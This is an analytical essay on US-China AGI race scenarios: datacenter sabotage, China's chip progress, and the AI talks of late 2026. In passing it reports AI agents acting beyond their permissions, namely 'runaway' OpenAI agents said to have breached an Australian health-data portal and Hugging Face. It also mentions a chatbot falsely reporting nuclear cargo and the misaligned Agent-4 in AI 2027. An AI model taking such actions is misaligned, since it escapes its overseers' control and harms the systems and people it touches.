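
In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later. American drones launch from hidden stores, the island's main chip plants explode, and automated command systems on both sides retaliate within seconds. When the war turns against China, it fires missiles at several American datacenters to switch off the AI that American forces are using in the battle, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues worry about attacks on datacenters for what they might produce later. The United States hits Chinese datacenters in return and warns that it will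 treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

In the other ending, China blockades the island and the two sides reach a nuclear standoff. Washington concedes enough to get a truce, and the European Union and some neutral countries station auditors at datacenters and chip plants. Each government sometimes accuses the other of cheating, but neither will start a war over intelligence it can't confirm. Arnold expected poor intelligence to cause attacks, but in this ending it also prevents them.

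Some of the weapons in this story need no further progress in AI. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from huts on lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and hit strategic bombers. If AGI comes in 2035, armed forces will have had ten years to improve such methods.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web version of the study, explains that the team also picked its scenarios as varied starting points for policy planning, so the number of scenarios that end in war does not show how likely a war is.

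### No finish line

Two of the other scenarios by Özcan and colleagues remove the motive for an arms race. In "The Plateau", AI companies run short of good data by late 2026 and their models stop improving much. Defence analysts conclude that AI won't bring a decisive military advantage, and talk of a race fades. The trade war continues, and both countries still fund AI hacking as one priority among many. In "Big AI", American agents transform office work and China falls well behind, but Beijing doesn't start an arms race because useful agents are not decisive in war.

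Progress did not stall in 2026, when the length of the tasks AI could complete kept doubling every few months. The stall scenario is still useful because it implies that if both governments decided a lead was worth little, they would no longer have a reason to race, even while models kept improving.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this belief is right. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories until owners had redesigned them around it, a process that took decades. An invention has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and companies and laws have to change. A smarter model doesn't speed up any of these steps. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. On this view, there is no moment when a country wins. A country six months ahead in models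 gains little if its hospitals and factories take twenty years to use them, which is close to Ding's argument about earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits its use for understanding a confrontation. An air force may adopt drones faster than a hospital adopts software, especially in wartime. Later in 2025, they and three *AI 2027* authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when strong AGI will arrive.

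Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* lies between the two views. According to an Astral Codex Ten post quoted by *L Rudolf L*, it has an "Extremely slow takeoff" and assumes that people will solve alignment. One reader argued that if AI is going to make most people economically useless, they should ask for guarantees of support now, perhaps in the American constitution, while their governments still need them. He thought aligned AIs might enforce such laws better than a president would.

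Solving alignment makes a rivalry easier to survive but doesn't end it. Much of Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint rests on the danger of losing control of AI. Without that danger, each government has more to gain from winning alone, so a slow takeoff with obedient AI could leave the two competing as hard as before, over a longer period.

### What more years would change

The largest change would be in China's ability to make advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Some private estimates were several times higher. The hardest step for China is EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team was testing a prototype.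 The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. romeo has China mass-producing chips with EUV machines in early 2031. That now looks possible but quick, since ASML needed many years to go from prototypes to mass production.

Export controls slow Chinese companies at once, but they also give Beijing a reason to fund its own chip industry, which helps China in the long run. In romeo's story, the government triples its yearly subsidies from $40 billion to $120 billion after it sees how poor its domestic chips are. If AGI comes in 2027, Washington benefits from the controls before the subsidies have had much effect, but by 2035 they have had time to strengthen China's industry.

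It is still unclear which way policy will go. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. In August 2026, according to HotHardware, Nvidia's sales forecast still included no datacenter revenue from China.

A delay could also leave China far behind in training compute. A commenter on *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* expected that without reliable AI agents by 2027, Chinese companies would have between a tenth and a hundredth as much as American ones, mostly because Beijing wouldn't make AI a priority. He also thought the largest American systems would stop growing quickly once each cost about $100 billion.

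China's advantage in electricity grows each year. In 2024 China added about 357 gigawatts of solar and wind power, while the United States added about 49 gigawatts of total generating capacity. Wind and solar plants produce well below their full capacity on average, but the difference is still large. This advantage would count only once China had enough chips to use the power. In romeo's story, American companies short of power build more compute abroad than at home in 2028, and Chinese spies find the foreign sites easier to enter.

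Open models could make a lead less useful. In the fastest scenario by Özcan and colleagues, a Chinese company publishes models close to the American ones, and by late 2028 Washington has mostly given up hope of a decisive advantage. Neither country attacks the other, but terrorists use a published model to plan an attack with a virus, and in one ending the AIs themselves are a danger. In spring 2026 the best open Chinese models trailed by a few months, a gap that would matter a great deal if takeoff lasted weeks but very little if it lasted ten years.

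The people in charge will change too. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi Jinping will turn 80 in 2033. A deal might outlive the leaders who made it, or a new one might drop it. Özcan and colleagues give an example in their "Diplomacy" scenario. In early 2029 the two presidents agree over a hotline not to let their companies release more capable models, though both go on developing them in private. In one ending a new American president, urged on by the head of an AI company, allows a limited exception in 2031, and Beijing does the same within days. (The next inauguration after 2029 is in 2033, so the new president would have had to take over mid-term.)

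In the other ending, dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty in late 2031, four years after the incident that frightened them into talks. That is fast for arms control. Formal negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and it came into force in 1997. In *AI 2027*, China and the United States have a few months. A later AGI would leave time to build the monitoring devices that *Plan A* needs, if somebody pays for them before the crisis. Axios reported a small start in September 2026, when it said the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

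### Calmer, or more equal?

The argument that delay calms the rivalry is strongest for accidents and misjudgments. A government with years to act can check an alarming report and wait for inspectors before it sabotages anything. The argument also holds if people stop believing that a lead would be decisive.

If they still believe it, delay may only change which country is frightened. China has the stronger motive to attack while it is far behind and expects to stay there. As it closes the gap, its motive weakens and America's grows. Neither has much reason to strike if both expect to stay level, but romeo's story passes through that point in about a year. The tie would have to last, and it doesn't when chip production doubles every year in one country and grows more slowly in the other.

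Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons much older than AI, so some risk of war exists each year whatever happens to AGI. If that risk were 3% a year, the chance of war before AGI would be about 6% if AGI came in two years and 26% if it came in ten. A scenario set in 2035 therefore has to allow for a war that a scenario set in 2027 can more easily leave out, even though the delay doesn't cause the war.

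Chips give China another motive to blockade Taiwan, and its strength changes over time. A blockade harms the United States as long as it depends on Taiwanese plants, and it harms China less as China learns to do without them. China already can't buy TSMC's best AI chips, though it still uses other Taiwanese ones. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be in Arizona, which would leave most of it in Taiwan. China would therefore be most tempted to use a blockade against American AI while it can manage without Taiwan's plants and the United States can't.

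The period when a blockade is most tempting and the two countries are close to level could begin around 2030 if China's chipmaking machines work, and end when enough American chip plants are running. If AGI arrived two or three years later than in *AI 2027*, the United States would probably still be well ahead in compute, with more time for talks than in the story. If it arrived in the early or middle 2030s, it could fall within the dangerous period. Building plants outside Taiwan early would shorten that period.

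## Is China racing for AGI, and do the stories create the race?

In *AI 2027*, China's General Secretary commits the country to the race for AGI in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner also expected Beijing to compete seriously once it understood what AGI would mean. By late 2026, that expectation could be compared with two more years of Chinese plans, budgets and chip purchases. It helps to consider companies and the state separately, because a Chinese company can want AGI while the government that regulates it cares more about putting AI into factories and hospitals.

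### What Beijing has put in writing

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee of about two dozen leaders, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, and the leaders may have meant only AI of that kind.

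Later documents are clearer, and they are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI Plus initiative, directing ministries and local governments to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and administration. The council set a target "penetration rate" for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It isn't clear what these percentages are shares of, so officials could probably claim to have met the targets without much difficulty. The council set no comparable target for model capability.

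In recommendations adopted in October 2025 for the 2026–30 five-year plan, the Party told officials to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry. It also promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies that includes chips, machine tools and basic software but not AI models.

In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave it nuclear weapons and space launch. He did so twenty months before an American commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. China's published plans don't adopt his idea. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China was nevertheless funding other routes to AGI, such as AI that learns by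 acting in the physical world, which analysts who watch only chatbots would miss. That would be a real gap in the evidence, although funding research on several approaches is far short of a crash programme.

### Money and chips

Bank of America estimated that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in AI in 2025, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from the government. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $410 billion that year, four to five times the estimate for all of China. The Chinese state's best-known new fund is meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan over twenty years, or about $7 billion a year if spread evenly, and that money is for quantum computing and hydrogen as well as AI.

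Nvidia's H200 chip is a better test of Beijing's priorities. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. Reuters also reported that in January Chinese authorities told customs agents the chip was not permitted and told companies to buy it only when necessary. The authorities later approved some purchases. In November, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips.

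China gave up a lot of computing power. *AI 2027* counts chips in H100-equivalents and gives China 3 million of them in mid-2026. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so two million H200s would have raised that total by two-thirds. A government that expected 2027 to decide the balance of power would surely have taken them.

Washington was also an obstacle, because it attached conditions to each sale, including testing and a cap on volume. A government that expects the contest to last until 2035 might also refuse American chips in order to win it, since every H200 that Alibaba buys is a sale that Huawei loses. The H200 episode is therefore strong evidence against a sprint, but not much evidence either way about a longer race.

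### What the laboratories want, and how far behind they are

Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his goal was AGI and that the ban on advanced chips troubled him more than money did. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

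They are less confident of winning. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones in the next three to five years at 20% or less. He complained that the American companies had far more compute for research, while his own team used most of its chips to serve customers.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a far smaller gap from Stanford's annual AI report, in which the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

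That percentage means very little. The scores come from a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the rating system uses only the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 points to both models' scores would shrink the gap to 1.6% and change nothing else. A 39-point difference means the American model wins about 56% of the votes. Both estimates can be right, because a seven-month-old model may write chat replies that people like nearly as much while doing much worse at the long research tasks that matter for an intelligence explosion.

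Neither figure is enough to establish intent. A state that only wanted good, cheap AI for its factories would also be happy to follow a few months behind, since following costs less than leading. Huxiu reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. If the accusation is true, it is evidence that companies are trying to keep up at low cost, not that there is a national project.

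Chinese models are spreading. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, American models had 76% of usage in September 2025. A year later, according to Huxiu, Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens a week there, about three times as many as American ones. OpenRouter's users tend to shop around for low prices, so the figure exaggerates China's share of the whole market.

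### Mid-2026 in the story and in fact

*AI 2027* describes China's centralisation of AI development in enough detail that it is easy to check. In the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, Chinese AI companies at first share only ideas while they finish the work already running on their machines. By the end of 2026, they share model weights and divide tasks, so that one datacenter trains a new model while another runs experiments, and the national site receives over 90% of new chips.

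Nothing in the public record resembles a secret collective of Chinese AI companies. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which they would be unlikely to do if they were about to join one. In September, by Huxiu's count, seven or eight of the twenty highest-rated models on the voting site were Chinese, and the companies behind them were still competing for customers. Chinese companies do share ideas and even model weights, but they publish them for everyone, including Americans.

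The Chinese government has increased its control over AI in smaller ways. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff could not travel abroad freely, and Reuters reported in November that Beijing had told state-funded datacenters to stop using foreign AI chips. These measures protect secrets and help Huawei, but they would also be sensible first steps towards centralisation.

A hidden project could exist without any of this showing. But the version in *AI 2027* would be hard to hide, because it takes researchers and chips away from companies that have shareholders, customers and public release schedules. The scenario was wrong about mid-2026 unless the whole industry has been deceiving the public.

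### How to tell a race from diffusion

"Diffusion" here means spreading AI through the economy, which Ding considers the real source of national power. It needs good models and many chips too, so a rising number of either proves nothing. These signs are more useful:

| Sign | A state racing to AGI | A state pursuing diffusion | Record to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips go | Mostly to one or two training projects | To many companies and industries | Many competing companies |
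| The best model weights | Kept secret | Published, so that firms can adopt them | Several leading companies still publish them |
| Official targets | A level of capability by a date | A level of use by a date | Levels of use |
| American chips on offer | Bought as fast as possible | Bought if they help more than they harm local chipmakers | Companies ordered them and officials discouraged it |

I expect the earliest reliable warning that China is racing for AGI will be when its companies stop publishing their models' weights. A government that believed a model could give it a decisive strategic advantage would not let a company post that model on the internet. Publishing makes sense for a company that is behind, since it undercuts the leader's prices, and Chinese companies might stop as soon as one of them took the lead.

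The evidence suggests that the Chinese state is currently pursuing diffusion rather than racing for AGI. But an army can adopt ordinary AI in ways that make a war over Taiwan more dangerous. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies.

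### How Chinese readers met *AI 2027*

If AI 2027 had alarmed Beijing, its reception in China might show it. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* searched the main Chinese platforms for coverage, with help from an AI search tool. It concentrated on 4–7 April 2025, the first days after the release, and analysed nine items: one news article, one forum discussion, two videos and five blog posts.

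Four of the nine left out the conflict between the two countries. The news article, which ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, removed every Chinese element from its timeline. One video, a 46-minute excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, stopped before the part about the race with China. The most faithful summary was presented as science fiction and had 24 views after two weeks. One blogger covered the theft of the model weights but called China "East Big" and left out the slowdown ending, in which the Chinese government falls.

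*AI 2027* itself was accessible in China without special software, even though its story includes a coup. The study suggests that writers may have censored themselves, and that the state may not have bothered to block the site because so few people were reading about it. It recommends watching whether the government begins to block foreign AGI forecasts or issue its own line on them, which might mean it has started to treat AGI as a matter of national security.

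The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is very weak. Nine items from four days can't show what leaders think, and several made the same mistake about the report's length, so their writers probably copied from one another. The study also has no comparison group. A reader asked for the same analysis of Western coverage, and without it nobody knows how many American technology bloggers also skipped the geopolitics because they found the software more interesting.

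A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, did reach an audience, with about 155,000 views, and its contributors wrote more freely. Some dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction", and some suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy. Many objected to China's role as the villain. A few concluded that their government should be tougher on the United States or take Taiwan. Critics of race stories worry about this reaction, though forum users don't make Chinese policy.

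### Can a story start a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case against such stories in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that many people in Washington came to treat a race with China for decisive AI as a fact, despite little evidence that the Chinese state was racing. The belief suited companies that wanted lighter regulation and more government help. Once officials act on it, they drop safety rules and close off cooperation, which gives China a reason to start racing.

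Whether a story can start a race depends on how much each country values winning. In the earlier example for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 3, a race 1 and holding back alone 0. If winning alone is worth 2, a country prefers restraint as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. A story that lowers this estimate from 60% to 40% would start a race that neither country wanted. If winning alone is worth 4, the story makes no difference, because the country races whatever it expects its rival to do.

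Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated this objection. They write in a note that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, that they are "emphatically" not doing so, and that they hope their story won't come true. Their intentions don't settle what effect the story has. The plot is a better defence, because the race ends with nearly everyone dead. A reader who believed that would value winning alone less. If that value fell from 2 to 1 in the example, the threshold would drop to a third, so a country would hold back even if it put the chance of its rival's restraint at only 40%.

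*AI 2027* therefore gives readers a reason not to race, by making winning look less attractive, and a reason to race, by making China look less trustworthy. The net effect depends on which part a reader remembers.

The best-documented case of American action provoking a Chinese drive is Beijing's "extraordinary measures" for chips, which are largely a response to the export controls Washington imposed in October 2022. Earlier talk of an AI race may well have helped bring about those controls, but the AGI scenarios can't have, because they came later. *Situational Awareness* appeared twenty months after the controls. Chinese leaders also had a domestic reason to pay more attention to AI in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success made its founder famous and he was among the businessmen invited to meet Xi Jinping.

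### Traces in Washington

In November 2024 the first recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Commission also asked for the government's highest priority rating, DX, for the program's supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this and reported in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that he had found no substantive proof.

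The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner predicted the Project, and closely resembles his prediction. That alone doesn't show that he inspired it, because people had compared AI programmes to the Manhattan Project for years. The commission may itself have influenced *AI 2027*, whose notes give OpenBrain's military contract a DX rating, the same rating the commission had requested a few months earlier.

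Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up under the control of Chinese AI. A similar argument wins in the scenario's race ending.

The interview proves that the scenario reached the second-highest official in the country, but not that it changed his mind. That February, two months before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. He saw the dilemma in the story and kept his earlier view.

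Influence can also favour restraint. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads AI at Meta, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Here the link is explicit, though one member of the minority party has little power to act on it. [Wang's essay was also a new text, and it owed its audience to his job as much as to the 2025 paper.]

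American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House uses the term for its new dialogue with China. They do so because Trump dislikes the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The term could mislead readers, because officials use it for any AI, including a customer-service chatbot, and not specifically for AI that far surpasses the best humans.

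### The talks that began in September 2026

US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new talks took place during trade negotiations in the United States, where Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held what Beijing calls the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore deal with both AI and tariffs.

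After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the whole agreement in two sentences. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording about super intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to write "AI".

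It is uncertain why the talks happened then. Huxiu points to a CNN report of 18 September about an incident during that spring's conflict with Iran. An American analyst had used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and a senior analyst stopped the boarding operation at the last moment. The negotiators met two days after CNN's report, which left very little time to add a new subject to trade talks, and neither government has connected the events. OpenAI's runaway agents are at least as likely a reason, since Bessent named out-of-control agents as a main concern in Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). *Plan A*, published in July, also proposed talks, but nothing public links it to the ones that took place.

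The US and China first have to agree on what to report through the incident channel, and experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would have a government report any AI agent that breaks into the other country's websites or other online systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent recently breached an Australian government portal for health data. Had the portal been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required the US to notify Beijing, while Chan's might not have.

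Triolo added that each government would first need a law or rule requiring its companies to report incidents. For example, after the July attack on Hugging Face was disclosed, OpenAI took four days to link it to its own agents, and Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that time. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China doesn't want the United States to define the threshold alone.

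Bessent set out broader aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that he described the channel, which they had announced six weeks earlier, as something they had agreed to establish. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

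Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included it. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which could equally refer to misalignment or to military use. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has answered that question or explained how it would verify the other's compliance.

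Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, kept export controls off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. The Commerce Department has since restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in datacenters abroad, which they had been renting instead of buying.

Military contacts may matter more in a crisis. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea, and the two countries' presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The participants in the military talks would be the people to call if a cyberattack on a datacenter coincided with an exercise near Taiwan.

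UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, gives 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Three days before that, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first item to deal with the companies' own work. By late November, the two countries had not agreed to limit what either may train or to let one inspect the other's datacenters. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could bear. His reason, which fits most of the scenarios, was that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

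## Which assumptions drive escalation in each scenario

Like McGuire's view of the September talks, the scenarios depend on the size of the gap between the two countries and what a lead is worth. The table compares five texts on the seven questions about speed, leads, theft, control, visibility, sabotage and deals. The last column covers the slow branch of romeo's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, in which AI takes over coding in January 2033.

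| Question | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | *Plan A* | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI improve once it does the research? | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Superintelligence about nine months after the superhuman coder | Fast enough for one project to win outright | Two months from top-expert AI to superintelligence, or about five years with a deal | Superintelligence after about two and a half years |
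| How much is a lead worth? | One to three years wins a war; months might | Officials fear that six months could leave the loser defenceless | Perhaps the power to disarm a nuclear rival | Enough to dominate | Enough to force a surrender |
| How large is the gap, and does theft close it? | Small, if China steals the algorithms | Two to six months; theft closes it briefly | Narrowing, and theft is hard to stop | A significant American lead, which published research closes | Chip output draws level around 2033, then China pulls ahead |
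| Who controls the projects? | The US government, from 2027 or 2028 | Companies, with growing state control | Companies or states | Companies, under limits that both governments set | Companies |
| Can each side see the other's progress? | China can, through spies | China can, until it loses its last spy | Mostly, and it should stay that way | Yes, through inspectors and monitoring devices | Yes, through spies |
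| Does sabotage work? | Perhaps, before the leader has new defences | The first cyberattacks do little | Yes, because datacenters are easy to damage | Yes, because both sides prepare for it together | It brings retaliation and a blockade |
| Is a checkable deal possible? | Only on a clear winner's terms | Not until AIs design the hardware | Yes, once threats have brought states to the table | Yes | The two sides sign one, and both cheat |

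All five texts assume that a large enough lead lets one country dominate the other, but they agree on little else. The two in which sabotage works, *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Plan A*, are also the most hopeful about a deal between governments. This is probably because no court can punish a nuclear power for cheating, so a deal needs some other penalty, such as sabotage of the cheater's AI project.

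The AI Futures Project's two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *Plan A*, differ on whether sabotage would work, largely because their datacenters are in different places. In *AI 2027*, China keeps much of its compute in a sealed site that American hackers can hardly damage. In *Plan A*, according to hardlyworking1, China builds its new datacenters in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. Governments can therefore partly decide whether sabotage will work, but they have much less control over how fast AI research speeds up.

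Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. Larsen points out that rival proposals, including those by Aschenbrenner and by Hendrycks and colleagues, are more abstract than *Plan A*, which makes their contradictions harder to find. For example, Aschenbrenner mentions that a losing China might lash out but doesn't work through what would happen next.

### Changing one assumption at a time

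*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) draws on a RAND method called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those whose failure would ruin it, and choose warning signs to watch for. Readers can also apply the method to a scenario by changing one assumption and keeping the rest.

Suppose a lead of a few months is worth little because armies need years to use new technology. In *AI 2027*, the White House would have no reason to plan attacks on Chinese datacenters in August 2027. Aschenbrenner's close race would be much less dangerous, though a lead of several years could still matter. In romeo's story, Washington would have less reason to sabotage Chinese companies. The threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be weaker but would remain, because a rival that lost control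 of its AI would still endanger everyone.

The October vote on Agent-4 in *AI 2027* might not change much. According to the scenario's summary, the company leaders and defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power if they slowed down, which would give them a motive to continue even if China had no AI programme.

The deal in *Plan A* would be harder to negotiate if Beijing were not losing the race, since that is part of why it signs. Fear of misaligned AI would then have to give Beijing more of its reason to sign, and it may be enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a game model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

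If stolen weights were useless to a thief, *AI 2027* would no longer include the theft of February 2027, the American cyberattacks or the military moves around Taiwan. DeepCent would probably be more than two months behind in October, which would weaken the case for keeping Agent-4 running. But China would have lost its quickest way to catch up, so it would have more reason to attack, as it would in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Aschenbrenner would consider the world safer if stolen algorithms were useless too. Little would change in *Plan A*, where companies publish their algorithms but not their weights, or in romeo's story, where spies don't need the weights.

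Copying also affects how risky an American pause would be. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. A company that depends on copying can catch up with a leader that stops, but can't easily overtake that leader. Without copying, the gap would start wider, but an American pause would be riskier because China would continue at its own speed.

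Slower progress would give governments more time to check their intelligence before acting. A supplement to *Plan A*, quoted by hardlyworking1, puts only two months between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence on its default path. A government that reviewed its intelligence every quarter might have no review in that time. It would have about ten reviews in romeo's slow branch, though romeo starts counting earlier, when AI takes over coding. That much time could let the White House in *AI 2027* check whether its fears were justified before planning a strike, and would make sabotage based on a false alarm less likely. The leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have longer to build its defences.

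In romeo's scenario, the US and Chinese governments have extra time but still attack each other, because Washington sees itself falling behind during that time. Extra time is most useful when governments use it for inspections, as they do in *Plan A*.

Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania. She says speeding up AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. That is plausible if the most dangerous period is the one before anyone knows who has AGI, since a faster pace would shorten it. But it would also leave less time to correct a mistake, and if the two-month figure is right, there is already very little.

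If sabotage always failed and both governments knew it, the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* would deter nobody. If only covert sabotage failed, states would have to threaten missile strikes. If all sabotage failed, the leading country in Aschenbrenner's scenario would be safer, because nobody could destroy its datacenters before it had new defences. Events in *AI 2027* would change little until 2028, when American cyberattacks start to work in the slowdown ending. In romeo's story, Washington would have no reason to try sabotage, and China would probably win without a blockade.

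A collapse of the deal would be more dangerous under *Plan A*, because the plan allows the world's datacenters to keep growing. hardlyworking1 reports that Larsen considers this wise only if hidden projects are a serious danger, inspections are reliable, and governments can reliably destroy the new chips if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that after a collapse the racers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the deal. They would keep that compute if sabotage failed.

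A reliable way to check a deal would have limited effect in these scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Washington ignores China's overtures because it would rather increase its lead. In romeo's story, each government already knows that the other is cheating, but there is no penalty for it. Cost is not the main obstacle to monitoring either. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacenter, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion site.

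Verifying compliance would matter more to Aschenbrenner's argument, because his main objection to a treaty is that one side could break out of it before the other reacted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would also let states move from threats to inspections sooner.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of victory, and concludes that a country would gain nothing by trying. A reader replied on the group's blog that China would benefit from the deal anyway, because it would slow the United States. The reader is right that an equal slowdown favours the side that is behind, even with perfect inspections. That is one reason Beijing might sign, but an American president would have to fear the race itself enough to accept the disadvantage.

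### What each crisis needs, and who moves first

None of these crises would happen in its present form without the belief that a lead in AGI can be decisive. Each also depends on a more specific assumption.

Aschenbrenner's crisis depends on China staying close to the United States in AI, which he expects to happen partly through theft. The crucial assumption in *AI 2027* is that American leaders trust their own AI. If they feared Agent-4 as much as OpenBrain's safety team does, they would have a strong reason to accept a pause. romeo's crisis would not happen if the West kept its lead in making chips, because Washington would not expect to lose in 2034.

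*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that a government would attack a nuclear power now rather than risk domination later. The seven questions don't cover this assumption. The United States decided not to attack China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which is some evidence against it, though the stakes would be higher with superintelligence. *Plan A* avoids its crisis only because an American president prefers a safe tie to a likely win.

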